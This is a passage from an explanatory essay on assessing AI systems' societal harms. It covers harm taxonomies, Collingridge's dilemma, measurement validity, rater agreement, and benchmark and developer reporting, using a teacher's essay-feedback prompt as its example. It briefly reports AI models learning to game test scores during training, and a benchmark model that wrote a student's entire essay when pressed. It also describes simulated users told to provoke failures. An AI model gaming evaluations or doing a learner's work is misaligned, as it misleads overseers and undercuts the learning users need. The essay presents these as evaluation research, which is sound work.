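# Why the Societal Harm of AI Systems Is Hard to Assess, and What Harm-Aware Prototyping Adds

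## What societal harm is, and when it can be looked for

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm society as well as their users. Societal harm is damage to groups, institutions or shared conditions of life, including damage that builds up from many small effects. Examples include an election in which automated accounts drown out voters and a welfare office whose staff can no longer explain the decisions they sign. Such harm is hard to assess because it may not noticeably affect any single user, and much of it may appear only after many people rely on the system.

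### Harm, hazard and risk

*Beyond the individual*, by the legal scholar Smuha (2021), defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts harms by whose interest suffers. Her example is a biased facial recognition system. A person of colour whom the system treats wrongly suffers individual harm. Other people of colour suffer the same setback, and the sum of these setbacks is collective harm. Societal harm, in Smuha's sense, is a setback to an interest that everybody holds, which in this example is the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Even people whom the cameras never film hold that interest. A broader definition of societal harm, as damage to groups as well as to institutions, also covers her collective harm.

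Smuha gives several reasons why this kind of damage escapes notice. It tends to appear late. It usually comes from repetition, and several organisations may each contribute a part, so nobody feels responsible for the whole. People affected may not know that an AI system played any role, and those who do know may find their own loss too small to complain about. Others have consented because they gain something, although their consent doesn't cover third parties. Pollution works in much the same way, since a thousand discharges can do harm even if each one is nearly harmless. But an oil spill is far easier to measure than a weakened rule of law. Harm is diffuse when it is spread over so many people or events that no single case shows it.

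Societal harm can occur without anyone breaking a law. In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade, trade policy adviser Heidi Lund argues that European Union rules cover technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, but not the cumulative effects of lawful systems.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) instead groups harms into five types by how the damage happens. The grouping is based on a review of 172 articles and frameworks, most of them from computing research.

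| Type of harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative | A system withholds resources or opportunities from some groups | Advertisers target housing advertisements by race, so some people see fewer homes to rent or buy |
| Representational | A system's outputs reinforce beliefs that rank social groups | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns pictures of Black women disproportionately often |
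| Quality of service | A system works less well for some groups | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's sense of control | A woman whose former partner keeps turning up learns that a second person is using her car's app |
| Social system | Effects accumulate in institutions, culture, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts create an illusion of wide agreement and sway votes |

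The types overlap, and one application can produce several at once. The last type, social system harm, is by far the loosest and seems to group many different problems together. In their first pass through the literature, Shelby and colleagues had 68 codes for what became social system harm, compared with 10 for quality of service, and its sub-types range from misinformation to the water that data centres consume.

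Shelby and colleagues' definition of harm also does not easily fit social system harms. They define harm as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation in the world, yet they describe social system harms as often indirect, downstream and without any single incident behind them. Smuha's definition fits these harms better, since an interest can be set back before anyone feels it. Even so, the five types are widely used and make an adequate list of places to look for harm, though Shelby and colleagues warn that any such list can divert attention from harms outside it.

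In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm but is not itself the harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI as a chain that links measurements to harms. Someone measures an attribute, which is an observable property of the system, such as how a lending model distributes its approvals. They then compare it with a criterion, such as equal approval rates across groups. Missing the criterion signals a hazard, and the harm occurs when people go without loans as a result.

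Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can both deserve attention. Domino and Weedon (2026) object to the habit of treating risk as an objective property of an AI model. They write in favour of a human rights approach in their opinion piece, *Who Is AI Risk For?*, but readers can accept this point without sharing that approach, because nobody can judge how likely or severe a harm is without knowing who uses the model and for what.

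### The essay-feedback tool

Suppose a teacher has a hundred essays to return and too little time. She opens a web page connected to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. She types an instruction telling it to act as an English teacher, read the essay below and comment on the passages that the pupil should revise. She pastes in an essay, finds the comments too harsh, adds a sentence asking for encouragement and runs it again. By the end of the afternoon she has a prompt that her colleagues could use.

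The instruction is a prompt, and she is a prototyper because she has used it to build a prototype, an early version of an application made to try out an idea and still easy to change or drop. An older kind of program for this job would have needed a large set of marked essays, somebody to train a model on them and somebody to write the software. A general language model already has the underlying abilities, so the builder only has to describe the task in ordinary language, perhaps with an example or two. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) gives a prompt that turns a language model into a detector of toxic posts with one line of instruction and two labelled sentences. Designers, writers, lawyers and members of the public now build applications this way. Many have no background in computing, and as Wang and colleagues point out, even computer scientists struggle to anticipate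 what their work will do.

A stakeholder is anyone a system affects, whether they use it (a direct stakeholder) or not (an indirect stakeholder). The direct stakeholders of the essay tool are the teacher and the pupils who work from the comments. The indirect stakeholders are the class next door, the parents and next year's teacher.

There is some evidence of what could go wrong for the pupils. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four language models comment repeatedly on each of 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are about thirteen. For each essay, they varied only one sentence in the prompt, which described the pupil as Black, for instance, or as having a learning disability. They then compared the vocabulary of the comments. When the prompt described the pupil as an English language learner, the models wrote more about spelling, tense and correct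 form, and less about evidence and argument. When it described the pupil as having a learning disability, they used "great", "try" and "simpler" more often.

To measure the shift, Tan and colleagues took the twenty words most distinctive of each description and counted how much of the feedback they made up, leaving aside function words and words about the essay topic. For English language learners, the share rose from 4.9 per cent with no description in the prompt to about 8.7 per cent. For Black pupils, it rose from 1.0 to about 2.9 per cent. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers had picked the words from the same feedback they then scored. The words themselves are therefore more informative than their increased frequency. The models, which included GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, were also old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

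A teacher who never mentions a pupil's background runs less of this risk. When Tan and colleagues gave the models only a name that suggested race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent. But a conscientious teacher who wants more suitable comments might well mention that a pupil is still learning English.

These findings establish a hazard, but the study examined comments and did not follow pupils, so it cannot show that anyone learned less. A pupil would be harmed if she repeatedly got notes about apostrophes when she could have used a hard question about her argument. Her teacher would have trouble noticing, because a reminder to capitalise "I" is sound advice for anyone. The pattern shows only when someone compares feedback on the same essays under different descriptions. In this study, the lists of distinctive words did not stabilise until there were about 300 essays per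 description, which is more than one class produces.

Other people could be harmed in other ways. Wang and colleagues describe a fictional teacher, Rosa, who builds such a tool at an under-resourced school in Vietnam and realises that checking its comments might take her longer than marking the essays herself. A teacher who does stop marking may also, over some years, lose her sense of what her pupils can do. Pupils who don't use the tool may compete for the same college places with essays that no model helped to revise, and future pupils at the school may inherit a writing course that has shifted, unnoticed, towards what the model comments on.

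The effect on the school system comes last and is the hardest to see. American school districts are already piloting feedback products such as MagicSchool and Khanmigo. If thousands of classrooms depend on a handful of models, a slight tilt in the comments is repeated across many of them at once. The gap between children who learn to argue and children who learn to spell could then widen without anyone having decided on it. This would show up in exam results only years later, if at all, mixed up with the effects of every other change in the schools. Apart from the tilt in wording, these routes are conjecture, but any inquiry into a prototype's societal effects has to begin with such conjecture.

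### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) lays out his argument that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology, and that these two conditions seldom hold together. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of the motor car, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Once those effects were plain, so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things as well. Collingridge's own summary, reprinted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" and adds that by the time the need is apparent,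 change has become expensive and slow.

The essay tool follows this pattern, except that its prompt stays easy to edit because it is only a few sentences. The arrangements around the prompt become hard to change as colleagues plan their week on the assumption of instant feedback, parents come to expect it, and the school signs a contract. On the first afternoon, the teacher can forbid descriptions of pupils, limit the tool to first drafts, or give it up altogether with little trouble.

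Collingridge thought prediction hopeless in the early days of a technology, so he recommended making decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), list other remedies he proposed, including keeping several options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. They also complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work.

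Being able to correct mistakes costs money, though, and Croy thinks this undermines the advice as Collingridge gave it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring the air or judged whether it was worth paying. Builders need at least a rough idea of which mistakes to expect before they can decide how much to spend on catching them. Croy responds by treating prediction as a matter of degree. For example, a forecaster in 1990 could predict much more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could about the petrol car.

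That seems right for applications built from prompts. The teacher's tool is new, but language models and schools are not. Earlier research, summarised by Tan and colleagues, had found that teachers tend to over-praise minority pupils' writing and hold back criticism. Someone who knew that research could have guessed roughly where to look for harm before running any model. However, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, observes that managing risk has been harder where the danger depends on how people respond to an innovation, and where the technology is diffuse and weakly defined. A general-purpose language model in a school meets both descriptions. Harms that resemble known ones should be reasonably foreseeable, but it should be much harder to foresee how schools will reorganise around the tool.

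Harm-aware prototyping means looking for an application's possible harms while building its early versions, in an attempt to use this partial foresight when the application is still easy to change. Much of the work is harm envisioning, which means listing, before anyone uses a system, whom it might harm and how. Harm-aware prototyping is not a standardised procedure. A team might hold a workshop, work through a checklist, search a public database of AI incidents or install software that suggests harms as they write the prompt. Wang and colleagues favour this stage because prototypers can still rethink the application's purpose as well as its design, and can still talk to the people it would affect. In their fictional example, Rosa decides that the likely harms outweigh the convenience, drops the tool and takes her list of harms to her colleagues.

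To find out whether the harms she listed are real, how large they are and which ones she missed, people can use measurement theory, tests of models, experiments with people, observation after release and further judgement in advance.

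## Measurement theory: what a number must do to measure a harm

A teacher might worry that pupils will become dependent on the essay tool. Finding out whether they do requires first deciding what counts as dependence, and careful people disagree about that. Measurement theory is the part of social science that deals with such problems. Social scientists have long used it to study ideas like democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and which people define in conflicting ways.

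### From a worry to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues apply this tradition to AI in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They adapt a framework by Adcock and Collier that separates four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which states which observable things count and how they combine. A measurement instrument is a procedure for obtaining values, such as a questionnaire, a classifier or a set of instructions for raters. The instance-level measurements are the values themselves, such as the value for one pupil or one comment.

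Their running example is text that demeans social groups. To systematize it, they choose the groups and list linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They define the amount of demeaning text in an output as the number of times these patterns occur in it. They settle this definition before considering whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or paid online workers should do the counting.

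AI researchers often measure a concept without first defining it, according to Wallach and colleagues. For StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models, paid workers received only a broad description of a stereotype. Each worker had to decide alone whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. The tests' scores therefore mix several definitions in unknown proportions.

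Dependence on AI is an equally broad concept. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found three main meanings: compulsive use that resembles an addiction, excessive reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional attachment. Suppose two research teams visit the teacher's school, one concerned with attachment and the other with skills.

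| Level | Attachment team | Skills team |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | "Pupils become dependent on the tool" | "Pupils become dependent on the tool" |
| Systematized concept | A pupil is dependent if she feels uneasy without the tool and cannot cut down | A pupil is dependent if she can no longer improve a draft without the tool |
| Instrument | A questionnaire on which pupils rate statements from 1 to 5 | Teachers switch the tool off for two weeks and mark a revision done in class, as they did before the tool arrived |
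| Measurement | One pupil averages 4.2 out of 5 | One pupil's mark for revision falls from 14 to 11 out of 20 |

The skills team would worry about a contented pupil who has stopped learning to revise but not about an anxious pupil who revises well, and the attachment team would do the reverse. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, make a similar distinction, since a student can hand over most of her writing without becoming emotionally attached. Neither team is mistaken, but if both publish their results under the heading "AI dependence", readers will think they disagree about the pupils when they are only using the term differently.

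Teams that agree on how to define a harm can still disagree about how to measure it. Researchers who study decision aids often measure reliance by how often people change their first answer to match the AI's advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out that a learner may have no first answer to change. The skills team has to choose whether its marks reward argument or correct form. If the tool's comments favour correct form, as in Tan and colleagues' study, marks for spelling could rise while the skill that matters, argument, declines.

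Published studies often use questions that don't match their definition of the problem. Dagnino and colleagues compared what each study set out to measure with the wording of its questions. They identified seven studies that defined the problem as overreliance in thinking. Only two of these used questions about that, while three used questions about addictive behaviour and the other two used a mixture or something unclear. The review also includes a study of compulsive use that counted agreement with the statement "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", and another that borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

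Writing the definition down separately also lets more people argue with it. A parent who could hardly object to the inner workings of a classifier can still object to the skills team's definition of dependence. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) notes that there is still little research on how to turn such people's experience into usable definitions.

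### Does the score measure the concept?

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is claimed to measure. Researchers have no known correct values for dependence to check a score against, so they have to judge validity from several kinds of indirect evidence.

Content validity requires the definition to cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else, and the instrument to match the definition. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a list of demeaning patterns that omits calling disabled people "inspirational", an omission disabled people themselves might notice. Dependence scales often have the reverse problem of including things that may not be dependence. Dagnino and colleagues point out that a person who always prefers ChatGPT for finding information may simply find it useful.

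Two instruments for the same concept should also give similar results, a property called convergent validity. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) compared students' own ratings of their overreliance with their measured behaviour and found a correlation of 0.355, which means the two share about 13 per cent of their variation. A school that relied on self-report would therefore misjudge many pupils. Discriminant validity requires instruments for different concepts to give different results. In one study that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, the questions about dependence overlapped heavily with those about anxiety over AI, so the two scores were bound to correlate whatever the respondents were like.

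Predictive validity means that a score predicts something outside the instrument. If the attachment team's questionnaire measures anything that matters for learning, high scorers should later write worse essays without help. Even a carefully made scale can lack this evidence. Hossain and Nawmi surveyed 382 undergraduates with a 20-item scale, tested its structure against rival statistical models and interviewed 14 of the students about their use of AI. But their questions about writing outcomes all took the form "I use generative AI tools to" achieve some result. These questions measured how much students felt they gained from AI, and Hossain and Nawmi warn that a student who hands everything over to AI should score high on them. The scale may well predict unaided writing, but their study could not show that it does.

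Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores. A school might stop pupils with high dependence scores from using the tool, including a pupil who relies on it because she is still learning English and gets little other feedback. Hossain and Nawmi propose no cut-off scores and leave the consequences of using their scale to later research.

Evidence of validity is also specific to the setting in which it was collected. More than half of the studies in Dagnino and colleagues' review sampled college or university students. Hossain and Nawmi's items are written at about an American eleventh-grade reading level, so the eighth-graders whose essays Tan and colleagues used might not understand them well enough to answer accurately.

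### Reliability and Cohen's kappa

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. A score can be reliable without being valid. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* reports an internal consistency of 0.93, out of a maximum of 1, for AIDep-22, a 22-item dependence scale. This shows that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, but not that the statements are about dependence.

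When two people sort cases into categories, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Suppose two teachers read 100 comments from the essay tool and each marks half of them as discouraging. By chance, they would both mark about 25 comments as discouraging and both leave about 25 unmarked, so pₑ is 0.5. If they agree on 60, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, which means they achieved only a fifth of the possible agreement beyond chance.

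The correction matters most for rare harms. If two teachers each flag five comments in 100 at random, they will agree on about 90 of them, because both leave nearly all comments unflagged. So 90 per cent agreement on a rare harm can be no better than chance. Related coefficients, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, handle more than two raters.

### Baselines, totals, politics and targets

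A valid and reliable score for dependence would still not measure harm. Harm implies that somebody is worse off than they would otherwise have been, and somebody has to choose the alternative for comparison. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define an event as harmful if it causes an outcome with lower utility for the person affected than some default. They imagine a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans better than doctors do overall but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family compares the patient's death with what a human doctor would have found. The hospital compares it with what could have happened under the best available policy, which was to use the system. Beckers and colleagues see room for such disagreement as a strength of their definition. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) also defines harm relative to a default and leaves the practitioner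 to choose it.

This choice can determine whether the tool appears to harm pupils or help them. Suppose pupils who have used the essay tool for a year average 60 marks on an unaided essay. They would have averaged 64 with full handwritten comments from their teacher, and 57 with the hurried ticks she actually had time for. The tool has lowered their average by four marks compared with full comments, or raised it by three compared with ticks. More data would not settle the dispute, because it is about which comparison to use. The hurried ticks are the fairer comparison for the teacher's own decision, but an education ministry that could hire more teachers should use the full comments.

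Baselines can also drift. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers of the most advanced AI variously compare their systems with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If every release only has to be about as safe as the last, total risk can rise without showing up in any single comparison.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows that summing the expected harm to each person can give counterintuitive or inappropriate answers. For example, the total is the same whether a thousand pupils each lose one mark or ten pupils each lose a hundred, though most people would think the second case much worse. If gains count as negative harm, large gains for confident writers can also cancel losses among pupils who are still learning English. The essay tool's possible harms also come in different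 units. Adding lost marks to a decline in a teacher's ability to judge her pupils' work requires a way to convert one into the other, and no measurement supplies it. Societal harm in Smuha's sense is even harder to total, because harm to an interest that everybody shares is not a sum of individual losses. It is usually better to report each harm separately, along with who bears it, than to publish one total.

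People may also disagree politically about whether something is a harm at all. Suppose a pupil cannot revise a draft without an AI tool. Someone who expects adults to write with AI may think the pupil is no worse off than one who needs a calculator for long division, while an English teacher may think the pupil has missed an education. They can disagree even if both accept every number the skills team produces. Whoever picks the definition of harm takes a side, and an explicit definition at least lets others see which side it is. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that evaluators should report the distribution of values instead of a single verdict. This is good advice where opinion is divided, but people agree about some harms. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite a survey in eight countries in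 which views on sexually explicit language varied widely, while people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful.

Even a good measure can stop working once people have a reason to improve the score. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) compare AI evaluation with schools that teach to the test. They think AI makes the problem worse because test results feed directly into the reward that a model learns to maximise, so no human has to work out how to game the test. This is somewhat overstated, since a model does not normally learn while it is being tested, but the feedback is direct when developers train against a score. Ordinary product design can have the same effect. If a school district judged dependence by how many pupils submit the tool's suggestions unchanged, a vendor could improve the score at once by requiring every pupil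 to alter one sentence before submitting, even though the pupils would be no better at revising.

### When raters disagree

Many harm scores depend on people's judgements of text, and people often disagree. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives agreement coefficients of only 0.27 for a large collection of ratings of toxic comments and 0.24 for a large collection of AI safety ratings. Agreement was also low among raters in Wang and colleagues' FARSIGHT study. Some researchers treat such disagreement as error and try to reduce it, while others think it reflects real differences in experience and want to report it.

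The case for reducing disagreement is clearest when raters have a rule to apply. If a school forbids comments that mention a pupil's background, the rule should mean the same in every classroom, and two raters who apply it differently cannot both be right. Röttger and colleagues call this the prescriptive approach and show that it can work. They had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. People who went by their personal feelings agreed 73.9 per cent of the time (kappa 0.20), while those with detailed guidelines agreed 93.7 per cent of the time (kappa 0.78). A short definition of hate speech was evidently not enough, since the third group, which received only that, did no better than the people who followed their feelings (kappa 0.15).

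By contrast, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found disagreement that seems to reflect different standards rather than carelessness. Three psychiatrists trained together on a scoring guide for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight factors. Their reliability, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed more about replies to suicidal users than about replies concerning attention disorders. One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the replies a 2 out of 5 for respecting boundaries, and explained in an interview that a reply deserved a high mark only if it openly said it came from an AI and not a professional. A colleague was content if a reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy, so the average of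 their marks represents neither view.

When the people who find a comment hurtful are a minority of the annotators, taking a majority vote or discarding disputed items can remove the evidence of harm to them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups had recognisable patterns of items that they judged unsafe and the majority judged safe. Yet of the hate speech datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 48 settled disagreements by simple majority and nine discarded the disputed items.

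Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training would have helped, because agreement would have required one psychiatrist to abandon a defensible view. Still, a line in the scoring guide stating whether a reply must identify itself as AI would probably have raised agreement on boundaries considerably, because the psychiatrists would not have had to decide that question themselves. Detailed guidelines had the same effect for Röttger and colleagues' raters. High agreement shows that people can apply a rule consistently, which they could also do with a bad rule.

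So the right approach depends on what the score is for. If someone with the authority to set the rule has already done so, disagreement is a fault in the raters or the guidelines, and it makes sense to work on both until kappa rises. If the aim is to learn how different people experience the tool's comments, low agreement is a finding, and the report should show results for each group. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of raters for each item, and it can be hard to tell a careless rater from one who really disagrees. Having people rate some items twice helps with this. Jafari and colleagues did not do so, and therefore cannot say how consistent each psychiatrist was. A prototyper with little time could first collect reactions from a few varied pupils, without trying to make them agree, and write the rule afterwards.

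### Whether product teams can afford it

A product team may change its prompt every week, while validating a questionnaire can take months. Wallach and colleagues report hearing from people who have no time, budget or desire to talk to social scientists. The researchers reply that people can use the four levels without a social scientist, though consulting one is wise when much depends on the result. They add that people who already think about their assumptions lose little by writing them down. These replies address the complaint that the approach is too academic better than the complaint that it is too slow.

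Several of the same researchers worked on *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which acknowledges that writing explicit definitions is demanding and expensive. The team had OpenAI's o3 write first drafts of definitions for hateful rhetoric and for empathy in chatbots. Some entries were circular, such as one that defined race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity. An expert gave both drafts on hateful rhetoric 1 out of 5 for clarity, but the version that the researchers had put together from a published paper also got 1. One of the drafts on empathy got 4.

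Models much newer than o3 would probably write better drafts, but those drafts would still need checking. The two experts, both co-authors, each spent about 15 hours checking three versions of a single concept. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether product teams find the method practical or whether it leads to better ratings. Their main defence, a fair one, is that the usual alternative is no definition at all.

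The effort put into measuring a harm should depend on the decision it informs. For a teacher deciding whether to share her prompt with colleagues, half a page is enough if she explains what she means by dependence, describes a pupil who would count as dependent and one who wouldn't, and names the alternative she is comparing the tool with. A school district about to sign a contract for thousands of pupils can afford a proper validation study and should run one before it signs.

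## Tests of models and simulated users

A validation study can take months, but a school district can look up test results for the language model behind a feedback tool in an afternoon. A model test scores a model's outputs on a set of inputs. Researchers often publish the inputs and the scoring rule so that anyone can compare models, and a test published this way is called a benchmark.

### What the tests cover

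Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of AI systems' ethical qualities from 257 computing papers. Their main search covered papers from January 2017 to August 2023 that proposed a way to measure how well a system meets one of eleven principles, such as fairness, privacy or dignity. For each measure, they recorded the principle and the part of the system it examines, which could be the data, the model, the output, the user's interaction with the output, or the whole system. They then judged which attribute, hazard and harm it concerned. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures separately and resolved their disagreements, and the lead author coded most of the rest. The harm labels therefore depend heavily on one person's judgement, while the counts by principle and by component required less interpretation.

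Four principles account for about 90 per cent of the measures: fairness (46.4 per cent), transparency (21.1), privacy (14.2) and trust (10.6). More than half (57.3 per cent) examine the model, 42.6 per cent examine its output, and some examine both. Only a quarter examine the interaction between the output and a user. Hardly any examine a whole system, except those that count energy use.

The HONEST score shows how many steps can separate such a measure from harm. Researchers have a language model complete sentences and calculate the proportion of completions that contain offensive content. In Rismani and colleagues' chain, the attribute is the harmfulness of the model's text. If the proportion is too high, the hazard is that people will come across such text, and the harm is the damage to the well-being of those who do. The test measures only the attribute. The product around the model affects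 whether the text reaches readers and what it does to them. Somebody also has to decide what proportion is too high, and only 26.9 per cent of the 791 measures came with any criterion. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component to harm that users experienced.

About a quarter of the measures (205) address social system harm, but all of these concern either how well people can understand a system or how much energy and other resources it consumes. None measures cultural, economic or political damage. Apart from some that track energy use or emissions, they also take little account of time, although this kind of harm builds up slowly.

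The search ended less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the review mainly concerns systems with a single purpose. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a later review that covers language models. For it, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from papers published up to 2024. About a fifth of the papers didn't define what they measured. Among those that did, 47.8 per cent used a contested definition, and "harmlessness" is a typical example. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without those, a district that sees one model score 81 for harmlessness and another 79 can't tell whether the first would still score higher on a new set of questions.

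A benchmark can measure its concept well even if its makers published no evidence that it does, so Branford and Kraft (2026) go too far in *The Benchmark Trap* when they conclude from this review that many benchmarks are largely useless. Their stronger point is about how scores are used after publication. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark for toxic language, relies on one automated classifier, Perspective API, to label text as toxic. Developers and researchers came to treat the classifier's output as the standard despite its known biases. Developers can also choose which results to report. Branford and Kraft cite Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the team behind the company's Llama 4 models had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

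### What developers report

Most buyers rely on the results that developers and outside researchers publish. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most by outsiders. They scored each one on seven dimensions, giving 0 for no mention of the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with too little about the method, and 3 for enough detail for a reader to understand the result.

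| Dimension | What an evaluator might examine | Release reports with nothing on it | Results from outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm | Stereotyped associations | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, culturally offensive images | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | Worse results for some groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental cost | Power use and emissions | 59% | 154 |
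| Privacy | Leaks of memorised personal data | 83% | 162 |
| Financial cost | The cost of training and running the model | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay and conditions of people who label data and moderate content | 92% | 0 |

Developers scored 0.77 on average and outside evaluators 2.64. The comparison favours outside evaluators, because a developer's report that omits privacy scores 0 for privacy, while an outside study of bias is included only because it covers bias and isn't marked down for omitting privacy. Still, a large share of release reports provide no information on each dimension, and outside evaluators can't fill all the gaps. For example, only the developer knows how many people labelled its data and what it paid them.

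Reporting has also become less thorough. Meta described its tests for bias in detail when it released OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reporting of environmental impact fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023. The averages for all developers are less steady, dropping to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and recovering to 0.66 in the third, when the sample contained only 11 models. The study includes no releases from 2026.

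To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit organisations that develop models. One said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, it was "something we downplay". The same person said evaluations tend to happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others blamed a lack of staff and good methods. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, but a lack of methods can hardly explain why developers stopped reporting emissions they had reported before.

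Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality or the concentration of authority. These effects depend on who uses a model and for what, whereas a developer can examine the seven dimensions in the table before anyone has built an application. This boundary is sensible for a study of release reports, but it means that a developer could score 3 on every dimension without examining how its model affects schools, workplaces or politics. The scores also measure how detailed the reporting is, not how good the tests are.

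### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the most comprehensive current attempt to test how models treat their users. It contains 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, some that already existed and some that experts submitted for the project. Each metric describes one behaviour that a reader could recognise in a conversation. Of these metrics, 460 test whether the model shows a desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and the other 349 test whether it avoids an undesirable one.

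For every metric, a language model wrote three scenarios and adapted each for a teenager and for an adult. In one example, a learner torn between a design course and a programming course asks the tested model to choose. A second model plays the learner. It has a persona, a goal, private instructions to provoke a failure, and a few planned moves, such as stressing at the third turn that enrolment is about to close. Otherwise it adapts to the tested model's replies, for at most six turns. An LLM judge, a language model that scores text in place of a human rater, then reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. Running six scenarios for each of 809 metrics on ten models produced 48,540 conversations.

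The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1 per cent. Of the 14 areas, they did worst in learning on both measures, at 45.9 and 16.3 per cent. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas but, when pressed, wrote the entire essay and called it "ready to paste in". Overall, models did slightly better with teenagers than with adults, but they were 26.7 percentage points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try on their own.

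All of these figures depend on the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna. When it judged 240 conversations three times each, its three verdicts matched in 82.5 per cent of cases. Outside experts also reviewed nine conversations for each of 18 metrics, and the judge agreed with the majority of them in 83.3 per cent of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.667). This is fairly good agreement, but it comes from at most 162 conversations, and only four metrics had four or five reviewers. On those four, pairs of experts agreed between 44.4 and 73.3 per cent of the time, and least often about whether a model had supported a learner step by step. Because the experts don't share a standard, the judge's verdicts on learning, which matter most for the essay tool, are hard to check.

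Some of the metrics also need work. All ten models failed every conversation on seven metrics about intruding on a user's planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the scoring rules before attributing the failures to the models. The ranking of models also needs care, because Luna was both the judge and one of the ten models tested. It came second, just behind another GPT-5.6 model. Having a judge from another developer score a sample of the conversations would be an easy way to check for favouritism, which the ranking alone doesn't prove.

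The project's website, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, turns the scores into an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades and describes ImpactBench as measuring AI's impact on human well-being. The paper is more careful, describing the grades as summaries of behaviour under test conditions, not of effects on users. Luna's F for promoting learning means that it seldom behaved like a good tutor in these conversations, not that its users learn nothing.

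### What a simulated pupil can show

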